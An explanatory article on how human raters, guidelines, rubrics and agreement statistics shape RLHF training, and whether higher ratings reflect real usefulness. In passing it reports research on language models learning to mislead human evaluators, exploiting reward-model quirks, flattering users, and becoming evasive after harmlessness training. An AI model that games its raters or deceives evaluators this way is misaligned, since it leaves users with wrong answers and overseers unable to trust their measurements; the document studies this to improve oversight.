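# Human raters and quality review in AI training: can they tell higher scores from real usefulness?

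## What raters and reviewers do, and where their judgments go

AI companies pay people to judge what their models write. Raters, also called annotators, score, rank or mark a model's answers according to the company's written guidelines on what counts as a good answer. Reviewers check the raters' work for quality and for compliance with those guidelines. The company then trains its models to produce more of what raters favoured. The best-known method for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

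The method exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can often recognise one. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists among the method's core intuitions that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. So the company uses ratings as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for usefulness, meaning how far an answer serves the purpose of the person who asked, judged with full information and after that person has acted on it. Training against the proxy usually raises the ratings. It is harder to say whether usefulness rises too, and the people a company would naturally ask are largely the same people who supplied the ratings.

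### One rating, from prompt to trained model

In an invented example, a company has its current model write two answers to a question about whether boiling tap water removes lead. The first answer, two sentences long, says that boiling leaves the lead in the water and slightly concentrates it as steam escapes, and recommends a filter certified for lead. The second runs to three paragraphs under a heading. It opens with a firm yes, claims that ten minutes at a rolling boil breaks down the lead compounds, and adds tips on letting the sediment settle before pouring. Only the first answer is correct, and someone who believed the second could keep drinking water that contains lead.

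A rater has a few minutes to compare the two answers on her screen. A common scale for this has five points, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used eight points, with no option for a tie. The rater is not a chemist, but she knows that boiling makes water safe from germs, and the long answer looks carefully written. She marks it somewhat better and comments that it has more detail and practical steps.

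Next the rating goes to a reviewer. He checks that the comment fits the mark and that the rater applied the guidelines, which here call for complete and practical answers. The long answer has more steps, so he approves the rating. He could have caught the error by looking up lead, but that is a separate and slower task.

Lambert explains that developers typically reduce even an eight-point judgment to a binary one before they train on it, so "somewhat better" and "far better" are recorded the same way. The long answer is now "chosen" and the short one "rejected". "Chosen" means only that the rater preferred that answer to the other one on the screen, so one answer in a pair gets the label even when both are wrong.

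The company uses this choice and many others to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until chosen answers tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. One mistaken choice about lead does little harm by itself. But if raters favour long, confident answers somewhat more often than accuracy warrants, on plumbing, tax and grammar alike, then length and confidence help predict what raters will choose. The reward model can then use both to score answers about lead without containing any information about lead.

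In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring text more likely. No rater reads the answers during this step, because paying people to score each one would cost too much. A slip about drinking water can therefore make an answer about tenancy law longer and more assured.

Companies mostly buy such ratings in bulk from outside vendors. In Lambert's example, a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and delivers ratings in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer expects to discard more of the early batches for poor quality, and hopes that the data is visibly improving the model by the fourth or fifth week. This check is circular if the team judges the ratings by whether the model's evaluation scores rise, and the evaluations miss the same problems as the raters. A batch of ratings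 like the one on lead will then pass as good data.

RLHF is only one part of the training a model gets after it first learns from internet text. Where a program can check an answer, as with a sum or a piece of code, developers can reward the model for passing the check, without using raters. No simple program can check whether an answer about lead suits a worried tenant. AI models have also taken over much of the writing of example answers that human contractors used to do. Academic work finds that preference ratings from AI models perform about as well as human ones, but according to Lambert, the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

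### Training, evaluation and the answer key

Only some judgments end up in a reward model. Anthropic pays such workers for tasks that include preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), according to a clause that ConductAtlas reproduces from the Claude Opus 4.8 system card.

When a company uses ratings for evaluation, it shows raters a finished model's answers, often beside those of its predecessor, and counts how often they prefer the new model. A wrong rating here misleads the company about the model but doesn't change the model itself. The error matters if the company is about to decide on a release.

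People also supply the answer keys that developers use to score models automatically. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two test sets with such keys. For QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), three to five people working without a time limit settled which answer was correct. For APPS, a set of programming problems, people also working without a time limit wrote an average of 34 tests per problem. Validating a test set means checking its key before anyone relies on it. This deserves slow, careful work because a mistake in the key counts against every model that gets the item right.

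Evaluation is less likely to reveal faults in training when both rely on the same kind of judgment. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) is a public site where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Developers use the votes to compare finished models. Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model on the votes because they are a widely accepted source of human feedback. If the people who supply the training signal and the people who judge the result share a weakness for long answers, the evaluation will tend to confirm the training. It would still catch faults in the reward model that no human reader shares, but it is poorly suited to finding faults that raters and voters have in common.

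### Paid raters and ordinary users

Paid raters follow guidelines, and a reviewer may look over their choices, but the prompts may have nothing to do with their own lives. Visitors to Arena and people who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a chatbot's reply judge answers to their own questions and know why they asked them, though they have no guidelines and nobody checks their votes. Companies may use these votes in training or keep them for comparing models. They can also watch whether users ask for the answer again, close the tab or write something angry.

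Users are sometimes better judges of usefulness than raters, because they can find out whether an answer works for them. Someone who follows instructions for resetting a router knows within minutes. But a tenant with lead pipes presses thumbs-up after reading the answer, not after a year of drinking the water, and he can't taste lead in it. Like the rater, he is judging how the answer looks to someone who doesn't already know whether it is right.

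The two groups therefore fail in partly different ways. Training on paid ratings also assumes, as Lambert puts it, that the rewards labellers express in a controlled setting mirror what users want later. He raises a related question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should also pick the better answer. Someone else might be less swayed by sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with people at the expense of accuracy. But a long conversation would be impractical if its author had to wait at every turn for someone else to choose.

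The paid workforce is large. About 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which takes the figures from Anthropic's risk report.

The work has also become more specialised. Elon Musk's company xAI cut close to 500 people, about a third of its annotation team, in September 2025; The Week (2025) quotes an internal email in which the company said it was scaling back general "AI tutors" and expanding specialist ones. Bianet described in 2026 how brokers such as Mercor and Surge supply AI companies with programmers, lawyers and investment bankers, who write complex prompts, evaluate a model's reasoning and grade its output. But by June 2026 xAI had paused its hiring of specialists, according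 to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). Some specialists may also be helping to replace themselves. Slashdot, summarising a Wired report, describes raters for Google, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, whose ratings seem to be used to train an automatic rater.

### Three rewards and the gaps between them

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards, each a number assigned to an answer given its prompt. The true reward, which they call the oracle reward and write as $R^*$, measures what the developer wants, such as correctness. Establishing it usually takes several experts with no time limit, which costs too much to do at scale. The human reward, $R^{\text{human}}$, is what companies collect in practice, typically from one person under a time limit. The learned proxy, $R^{\text{train}}$, is a cheap automatic imitation of the human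 reward, usually a reward model, and is used to guide training. In the invented case, the short answer has the higher true reward, but the long one has the higher human reward. If the proxy has learned well from ratings like that, it also scores the long answer higher.

When raters hurry or lack the knowledge to check an answer, they rely on shortcuts, and the human reward differs from the true one. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, sycophantic or verbose.

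The proxy differs from the human reward for a different reason. A reward model is an imperfect copy of the human reward, and training can push the language model towards text that scores well for reasons no person would endorse. Lambert mentions models that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives those tokens a high score. Wen and colleagues cite a summarisation system from 2017 that did well on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap, with summaries that people could barely read. Anyone who looks at the output can see failures like these and reject it.

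The distance between the proxy and the true reward includes both errors, and it is the distance that matters in the end. The raters' error is harder to see because an answer that exploits it looks good to the people checking it.

Wen and colleagues watched evaluators test code and found that they mostly tried a few simple inputs. As a proxy for this, the team used whether a program passed the two simplest tests for each problem. The proxy correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, not far below the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. Correctness, measured by passing all the tests, predicted the verdicts less well, with a correlation of 0.49. There were only ten evaluators, all students, and the proxy was made to fit their habits, so the exact numbers should not be applied to other work. But the ordering fits the team's finding that training models against such proxies raised human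 approval while correctness barely changed.

The popular form of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Before anyone trained models on ratings, thorough, confident answers may well have been more accurate on average. But once training rewards thoroughness and confidence themselves, a model can produce both without being more accurate.

During training, the company sees the proxy reward rise. Afterwards, it can pay raters and see whether the human reward rose. The question is whether the raters, the reviewers and the people who run the training can tell from the evidence they have whether the true reward rose too.

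Higher scores often do reflect real usefulness. But Lambert describes over-optimisation as training against a proxy past the point where the real goal stops improving. The true objective first gets better and then gets worse, and somebody has to notice when that happens. Wen and colleagues use correctness on tasks with a known answer as the true reward, but usefulness is broader. A panel of unhurried experts could establish that boiling does not remove lead, but not whether a tenant given that short answer understood it and bought the right filter.

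### Consistent ratings and valid ones

A company that wants to know whether to trust its ratings will probably first check whether they agree. This tests reliability, which is whether an item gets the same judgment when the same rater or a different one judges it again. Validity is whether the ratings measure what the company intends. If five raters compare the two answers about lead and all pick the long one, their reliability on that item is perfect, even though they chose the less useful answer.

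A rater who knows the subject can still measure the wrong thing. In *Position*, a paper on whether ratings reflect genuine preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) consider raters who have to judge how "helpful" an answer is. One takes the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, a third actionable. The first rater may apply her reading consistently from week to week and score well on a test of consistency, although she isn't measuring what the company intended. When such raters disagree, they have in effect answered different questions, though they may appear to want different things from an answer.

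Ghafouri and colleagues expect raters to have stable preferences, and their ratings to be informative, when one answer is clearly better than the other. They worry about judgments that depend on an abstract or contested word. For those, they argue for fixing the rating task itself, mainly the wording of its criteria. Hiring more raters to apply the same ambiguous word would only give a more precise average across different interpretations of it.

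## Writing the guidelines: how instructions can set the wrong target

In the invented case about lead in tap water, the reviewer who approved the wrong answer was following the company's guidelines. Whoever wrote them had forgotten to say that reviewers must confirm an answer is true before counting its steps.

A rater makes an error of her own when she misreads an answer, hurries or clicks the wrong box. A colleague who judges the same pair may well get it right. A guideline error lies in the request itself, so every rater who follows the guidelines carefully will repeat it. Suppose that rater $j$ gives answer $i$ the score

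$$r_{ij} = u_i + g_i + e_{ij},$$

where $u_i$ is the answer's usefulness, $g_i$ is the amount by which the guidelines inflate or deflate its score, and $e_{ij}$ is that rater's own slip. If the slips are independent and average out to zero, the mean score from many raters settles at $u_i + g_i$. Hiring more raters gets rid of the slips and leaves the guideline error where it was. (Habits that raters share don't average out either.)

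Checking whether raters follow the guidelines can make this worse. Suppose ten raters compare the two answers about lead, and one of them is a plumber who knows that boiling water can't remove lead. He picks the short answer, while the other nine apply the guidelines. The reviewer counts the plumber's choice as the error, and the company may correct him or stop giving him work.

A company can also pass on its own idea of a good answer through hiring, before raters read any guidelines. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose the raters for InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model trained on human ratings. Candidates ranked several model outputs, and the team compared their rankings with its own, looking for roughly 75% agreement. A test like this screens out careless people, but also anyone who disagrees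 with the researchers for a good reason. A separate group who had not taken the test later preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, so the result probably didn't depend on which people OpenAI had selected. But if both groups worked from the same instructions, their agreement isn't evidence that the instructions were right.

### InstructGPT: one ranking for training, another for the test

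OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this work, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. For the final evaluation, it asked them to judge whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and defined each word with examples. A helpful output answers the question the user meant to ask, even if the user worded it badly, and doesn't ramble. A truthful output corrects a false premise. For example, if someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should point out that she didn't.

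When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, raters had to rank the more truthful and harmless output higher in most cases. They could prefer the more helpful output only if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and if the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice.

For the training data, Ouyang and colleagues used the opposite order. They told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, even though they describe the evaluation order as what they really cared about. Training a model to put truthfulness and harmlessness first would have meant deciding when it should refuse a request, which depends on the application. A model that learned to refuse too readily would also turn away innocent requests. The team left the problem for later.

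So a rater labelling training data could pick an output that a rater in the final evaluation would reject, even if both followed their instructions correctly. The reward model learned from the first rater. The damage seems to have been limited, because the two orders of priority favour the same output on most prompts. Evaluators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. On tasks where the output should use only information in the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT models made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%), so truthfulness apparently improved despite the helpfulness-first labels. The two orders favour different outputs only on prompts where helpfulness and truth conflict, and these are too rare to have much effect on an average win rate. Still, OpenAI tested the model by a stricter standard than the one it trained on. If it had reused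 the training instructions for the test, a model that was helpful at the expense of truth would have scored well.

All 19 raters who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear. But raters can find instructions clear without being able to tell whether they set the right target. In a separate task on toxic text, the published instructions were inconsistent. Raters scored "continuity", or how plausibly an output carried on from a given opening. The instructions give a scale from 0 to 2, then describe scores of 1, 4 and 7, with 7 as excellent, and later assign a plausible output a 2. The 2 looks like a leftover from an earlier version. There's no sign that it spoiled the results, but a rater who took it literally on the seven-point scale would have scored good outputs near the bottom.

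### Anthropic's undefined "helpful"

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) took nearly the opposite approach at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They wanted to find out how well their training methods worked, not to prescribe what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, so they mostly let the raters decide.

If the guidelines leave helpfulness undefined, researchers who have a mistaken idea of it don't impose that idea on every rater, and raters can respond to whatever matters in a particular case. But nobody can check a rating against an unwritten standard, and the resulting data contains the raters' choices without their reasons.

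Suppose a user writes, "I failed my driving test again." One model answer lists the most common faults, another offers sympathy, and a third explains how to book a retest. Ghafouri and colleagues describe three readings of "helpful", and raters with different readings will each pick a different answer. If a company mistook this for a difference in taste, it might build a model that adapts to each rater, when it only needed to ask raters a clearer question.

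Ghafouri and colleagues suggest two ways to tell whether raters differ in taste or in how they read the criterion. One is to ask raters how they understood it. The other is differential item functioning analysis, which is roughly a method from psychological testing for finding items on which two groups respond differently even though they are alike in the quality the test is supposed to measure.

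Anthropic did make one important decision for its raters, which was to collect judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness separately, as *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, explains. In one task raters picked the more helpful response, and in the other they tried to provoke the model into harmful responses and picked the more harmless one. This made each judgment simpler because no rater had to weigh helpfulness against harm. But raters judging only harmlessness have little reason to mark down a vague refusal. *Constitutional AI* notes that models trained to be harmless tend to be more evasive and less helpful. Careful raters could produce that result by answering the question as Anthropic put it. How evasive the finished model is would then depend partly on how much of each kind of data goes into training, which raters don't decide.

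### Project Lily's targets for style

OpenAI's current guidelines are not public, but *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media, draws on leaked documents about one of its rating programmes. Hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique its replies. OpenAI calls them "prompt reviewers", although they judge the model's replies and not other people's ratings. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, each contractor first summarises what the user was trying to do, then critiques several versions of the reply and scores them from one to seven.

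OpenAI wants replies with less sycophancy, fewer emojis, less "AI-speak" and more restrained, professional language. It also doesn't want ChatGPT to claim experiences it hasn't had. For example, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, the chatbot may write that it found some information, but it may not begin a sentence with "as a chef, I like to...".

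Guidelines like these can correct a fault in the ratings. If people tend to reward flattery, a company that leaves "helpful" undefined will collect ratings that do the same. Explicit instructions to mark flattery down help counter that tendency. OpenAI has a particular reason to include them, since its GPT-4o model drew heavy criticism for sycophancy.

Most of the style targets are also easy to apply. A rater can notice emojis in an answer about tax without knowing anything about tax. Judging whether the advice is right takes more knowledge, and Tom's Hardware reports that the project doesn't grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. The long answer about lead would do well under such a scheme if it had no emojis or flattery. A rater who didn't know that boiling leaves lead in the water would see no obvious mistake in it.

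Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team probably checks accuracy, which seems likely. OpenAI would then have to decide how to weigh a score of six for the reply against a fail for its accuracy. If the fail doesn't override the six, or if the second team checks only a small sample, scores could rise mostly because replies become more polite.

One of the contractors said that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict each other. Some change is healthy, and Ouyang and colleagues also revised their instructions as they worked out what they wanted to measure. But a reply that earns a six in March may deserve a four in April under new guidelines, and a company that pools scores from both months without recording the change will treat them as the same measurement. Mercor handles payments for the project, according to IBTimes Australia. Its *Writing great instructions* recommends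 logging each clarification in a spreadsheet, because people who join a project late struggle to follow changes that exist only in a chat channel.

### What the guideline writer has to decide

The person who typed a prompt usually knows what it was for, but the rater has to guess. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters may have misread what users wanted. They told raters to infer the user's intention as best they could and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Intent was unclear in about 8% of the test prompts. Project Lily's written summaries improve on this because someone checking a low score can see whether the rater disliked the reply or misunderstood the request.

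For borderline cases, though, OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT had raters consider which output they would rather get from a customer assistant. This is easier to answer, but it replaces the user's purpose with the rater's taste. About three-quarters of the raters who answered the survey were under 35, and more than a third had a master's degree, so their taste may not have matched the users'.

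The company also has its own purposes. Although some users like emojis, OpenAI has chosen restrained, professional language. Overruling users can be right, as when they like flattery. But if the guidelines combine the company's preferences and the user's needs in a single score, a higher score doesn't show which of the two the model now serves better.

The strictest rule for ranking accuracy against tone would be that a false answer can never beat a true one, however pleasant it is. OpenAI's rule for the InstructGPT evaluation was more flexible, which makes sense for many tasks. If a user wants a bedtime story about a bear, a lively story with a small slip about hibernation is better than a dull, accurate one. But the rater has to recognise when the stakes are high, which can be hard if a question about boiling water looks like a request for a household tip.

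The guideline writer has to decide how raters should treat claims they can't check. A rater who doesn't know that a claim is false can't mark it down, however highly the guidelines rank accuracy. If raters are told to go by what they know, they will miss some confident falsehoods. If they are told to treat every unverified claim as false, they will rate a correct specialist answer below a vague one. Raters could look things up, but that takes longer, and a company that pays for a few minutes per comparison would have to pay for more.

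Another option is to give the rater a correct answer to compare with. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried this with five AI models in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, a test of how well models judge legal answers. Each model had to pick the better of two answers, with and without a reference answer. All five did better overall with the reference, and GPT-5.2 rose from about 81% correct to 89%. But two did worse when judging drafts of legal documents, perhaps because a good document can take many forms. The size of the gain may differ for human raters, but a reference answer should help most when a question has a definite answer, as the one about lead does.

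Sometimes the best solution is to drop a question. OpenAI at first asked raters to mark whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped this because raters had to speculate too much about how people would use the output. It replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the output contained violent content or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Raters can mostly answer these by reading the output, but an output can avoid every item on such a list and still hurt someone who relies on it. OpenAI's final form did keep a question about harmful advice, which still requires some speculation.

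Guidelines also determine whether raters can answer "I can't tell." In the InstructGPT evaluation, raters had to mark a tie when they couldn't work out which of two flawed outputs was more likely to do harm. OpenAI's rating screen also encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality. A tie could therefore mean "these are equally good" or "I don't know which is worse," which call for different responses from the company. The team dropped ties when it trained its reward model. That keeps guesses out of the data, but the reward model then learns little from the comparisons raters found hardest, and it still has to score answers of that kind. Anthropic's early scale had no tie option, so raters who couldn't decide had to pick a side, and their guesses went into the data as preferences.

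Researchers who study opinion surveys have long dealt with this problem. Ghafouri and colleagues recount that people often give opinions they don't hold, because they want to be cooperative or don't want to look ignorant, and that results change dramatically when "I don't know" is an option. Raters have another reason to guess if their pay depends on finishing.

A separate "can't judge" button would help, although some raters would use it to avoid slow items. Raters punished for using it would soon go back to guessing, so it would be better to count the clicks by topic. If raters keep pressing the button on questions about tenancy law, the company probably needs raters who know the subject.

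### Rubrics

Developers now often break the overall judgment into a rubric, a list of separate criteria with points attached. A person or an AI model goes through an answer, marks which criteria it meets and adds up the points. Rubrics are useful mainly because a specialist can write down once what a good answer needs, and graders who know less can then apply those criteria to many answers. The marked criteria also show why an answer got its score.

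Huang and colleagues had people with legal knowledge write the rubrics for their test from a reference answer, the task requirements and the relevant law. They used a simple rule to score answers where one would work, as with predicting a prison sentence, and had an AI model score the rest against the rubric. They also changed most of the questions to require the reasoning behind the conclusion, because an answer can reach the right conclusion through bad law. They then chose pairs of answers with clearly different scores, had a person check each pair against the same rubric, and kept only the 1,331 pairs where that person agreed with the automatic result.

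A rubric fails when a criterion is missing. In another invented example, a parent writes: "We've just found out that our pipes are lead. I make my baby's formula with tap water. What should I do tonight?" Both answers explain that boiling won't help and recommend a filter certified for lead. Answer A also tells the parent to use bottled water for tonight's formula. Answer B covers water testing and the danger of lead to infants, but advises the parent to use water from the hot tap until the filter arrives. That advice is harmful, because hot water dissolves more lead from pipes than cold water does.

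| Criterion | Points available | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that boiling does not remove lead | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Recommends a filter certified for lead | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Suggests having the water tested | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Explains why lead is dangerous for infants | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Uses plain, calm language | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **15** | **10** | **15** |

B gets full marks and A gets two-thirds, although A is much better for this parent. The grader has applied every criterion correctly, and another careful grader would reach the same totals. The rubric's writer listed what a good leaflet about lead contains but left out what the parent should give the baby tonight. Anything not on the rubric, including the advice about the hot tap, has no effect on the score. A rater who only had to pick the better answer might at least have wondered about that advice.

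If the writer adds six points for naming a safe source of water for tonight and takes off eight for recommending the hot tap, A scores 16 of 21 points and B scores 7. The weights matter as well as the list, because with only four points for the safe source and no penalty, B would still have won by 15 to 14. If developers also use such points as a training reward, they will reinforce answers that cover the listed items, but nothing will discourage bad advice that nobody listed.

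Huang and colleagues checked their work by having people judge 5% of the pairs again without seeing the earlier verdicts. Two people agreed about 79% of the time, and people agreed with the automatic scoring about 80% of the time. Agreement between people ranged from about 65% on legal analysis to 96% on drafting. These figures suggest that people can apply the rubrics fairly well. But graders who share a rubric also share its omissions, so two people using the rubric about lead would agree that B is better. Discarding the pairs on which person and machine disagree doesn't help either, since both would have chosen B.

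To find a missing criterion, somebody has to judge the answers without the rubric. A company could show each pair of answers to a children's nurse who has never seen the rubric, ask which one she would want the parent to read, and look into every pair where her choice contradicts the rubric's scores. Some conflicts will be her mistakes, and a new criterion will resolve others. This review would take a good deal of specialists' time, which the company was trying to save by having them write the rubric only once.

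## Measuring whether ratings are consistent, and what consistency does not show

Comparing raters is an appealing way to check a batch of ratings, because nobody has to know the right answers. But when two raters follow the same guidelines, the answer's usefulness and the guideline error are the same for both. In the earlier formula for a rating, these two terms cancel when a company subtracts one score from the other:

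$$r_{i1} - r_{i2} = e_{i1} - e_{i2}.$$

The comparison therefore measures how large the slips are. It contains no information about the guideline error.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgment. If they pick the same answer in 90 of 100 pairs, it is 90%. But two people who flipped coins would also agree on about half the pairs, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

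$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the agreement the raters reached, and $p_e$ is the agreement they would reach by chance if each used every label as often as before but without looking at the items. Kappa is 1 when they always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less often.

Suppose answers are placed on the left or right at random, and each of two raters picks the left one about half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%. If the raters agree on 90 of 100 pairs, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, which most teams would be pleased with.

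Now suppose that both raters mostly go by length. Each picks the longer answer in 95 pairs, and their five exceptions don't overlap, so they agree on the other 90. If the longer answer is better in only 55 of the pairs, each rater is right between 50 and 60 times, depending on how good the exceptions were, while random guessing would be right about 50 times. So two raters can reach a kappa of 0.8 even if they can barely tell the better answer from the worse one.

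Kappa doesn't detect the raters' preference for longer answers because their choices are labelled "left" and "right". If an analyst relabels the same choices as "longer" and "shorter", chance agreement rises to 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa falls to about −0.05. The raters therefore agree no more than their shared preference for length would produce by chance. Relabelling is an easy way to check for a habit that somebody already suspects. To judge whether the habit is bad, someone still has to find out which answers are better, because the relabelled kappa would be the same if longer answers were better in 95 of the pairs.

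Raters can also agree almost perfectly and still have a kappa of about zero. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether AI assistants apply what they have stored about a user at the right times. Two people judged whether the user's request was natural and answerable in 400 of the test's situations. One accepted 397 and the other accepted 394. None of their rejections overlapped, so they agreed on 391 situations, or 97.75%. But two people accepting at those rates would agree on 97.77% by chance, so kappa was −0.010. On another question, both accepted all 400 situations, and kappa was undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

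These two may have been careful despite the low kappa, since nearly all the situations were probably fine. But their agreement is no evidence that either of them can recognise a bad one. This matters to a company looking for rare, serious failures, such as dangerous advice in one answer out of a hundred, because two raters could agree on 98% of answers without ever flagging the same dangerous one.

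Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, including cases where each rater has judged only some of the items:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha can also weight disagreements by size, so that on a five-point scale, "A much better" against "A slightly better" counts as a smaller disagreement than "A much better" against "B much better".

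Alpha has the same difficulty with rare labels. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how language-technology papers describe their raters, notes that alpha can turn negative for rare categories. The people who coded the papers for the survey agreed exactly on 79.2% of items, with an average alpha of 0.585. A reader would probably think better of the coding after seeing only the first figure than after seeing only the second.

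### What an agreement figure compares

Ouyang and colleagues reported that the raters who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. With two choices and chance agreement of 50%, that corresponds to a kappa of only 0.46. A separate group that had not taken OpenAI's screening test agreed about 77% of the time, so screening raters for agreement with OpenAI's researchers evidently didn't make them agree more with one another.

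An earlier OpenAI project trained a model on people's comparisons of summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported that hired raters agreed with the researchers about 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The 77% measures how often raters matched the judgment of the people who set the task, which was about as often as those people matched one another. A rater who disagrees with one researcher may therefore agree with another, so a single researcher's opinion is a weak standard for judging whether a rater is right.

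*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its raters only about 63% of the time in the data for its early helpful and harmless assistant. Wu also had 50 online recruits judge pairs from the same dataset, and they matched the recorded choices 56.1% of the time. Anthropic had left "helpful" undefined, which may have lowered agreement. The two answers in a pair may also have been closer in quality than OpenAI's, and the figures alone aren't enough to separate these explanations.

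How often raters agree depends heavily on the question. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56.0% of the time, with an alpha of 0.118. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters judged each of 400 pairs of replies for dementia care and reached an alpha of 0.59. The two people who checked *PairPref* marked which candidate replies were acceptable, and they agreed on 87.72% of 1,580 judgments, with a kappa of 0.728. But each situation had four candidate replies, and the two approved exactly the same set in only 62% of situations, so a company could honestly report either 88% or 62% agreement from almost the same data.

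Agreement rates also depend on whether the comparison is with one person or with a majority. The AI judge in *STATe-of-Thoughts* matched the majority of human raters 72% of the time, while individual raters matched each other 56% of the time. That gap doesn't prove that the AI judge was better than a person, because a majority vote averages out some individual errors and is therefore easier to match. A fairer test removes one person from the group and compares both that person and the AI judge with the remaining raters. In 84.1% of such comparisons, the AI judge agreed with the remaining raters at least as often as the removed person did.

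Averaging can make the overall result of a rating exercise very consistent, even if single ratings are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people which placement of an advertisement in a chatbot's answer they preferred. The team repeatedly split the ratings into random halves and estimated the preferences separately from each half. The agreement between the halves, called split-half reliability, was 0.975 when the answers labelled the advertisement and 0.966 when they didn't. A company that gets a figure like this can expect a similar result from repeating the exercise with similar people. But any habit that most of those people share will appear in both halves and make them match more closely.

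### Asking the same rater twice

Two raters may disagree because they want different things from an answer, or because one of them would have chosen differently on another day. A test-retest check helps distinguish these causes. The company shows a rater an item she judged some time ago, hides her earlier judgment, and compares it with her new one. It should also reverse the order of the answers, so that a rater who always clicks the left one doesn't look consistent.

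Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scored the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale. When they rescored some pairs after a substantial delay and in reverse order, every new score was within one point of the original. Yet agreement between different raters (alpha) was 0.606 for similarity of form and only 0.329 for similarity of meaning. One point is a generous margin on such a short scale, but these raters seem to have had fairly stable standards that differed from person to person. A company that looked only at agreement between raters might have attributed the differences to carelessness.

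*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found that preferences between answers were less stable. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history. The AI model had seen personal details about them when it wrote only one of the answers. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The other 24 may include ties as well as reversals. Participants repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called one answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better".

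A simple model helps to interpret the 68%. Suppose a person has a settled preference in every pair and reports it correctly with probability $q$ each time, and that her slips on the two occasions are independent. She then repeats her choice with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2,$$

which equals 0.68 when $q$ is 0.8. One choice in five would go against her own settled preference. Two people with identical preferences would also agree only 68% of the time, which is not far below the agreement between InstructGPT's raters. So disagreement of that size doesn't necessarily mean that raters want different things.

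The study is too small to support much more than that. If the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 68% would run from about 57% to 77%. The real uncertainty is larger because the comparisons came from only ten people. The difference between "much" and "slightly" could also be due to chance, although it is in the expected direction.

Because of this difference, the team tested its reward model only on the "much better" choices. This makes the test labels more consistent but leaves out close calls, which usually count as much as firm choices in training.

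A rater who chooses differently when shown the same pair of answers again hasn't always made an error. If the answers are equally good, a competent rater may choose at random, and she will then repeat her choice only half the time. To judge a rater by her consistency, a company has to include pairs in which one answer is clearly better. Even then, a rater who always picks the longer answer will get a perfect consistency score.

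These checks are harder to run on ordinary users. As Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out, a platform can't require users to judge the same pair twice, and it can't give them prompts with known answers, because the users write the prompts. Cai and Li propose showing each user answers from two different models, one stronger than the other, and recording how often the user picks the stronger model's answer. They assume that user $j$ does so with probability

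$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta_j\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

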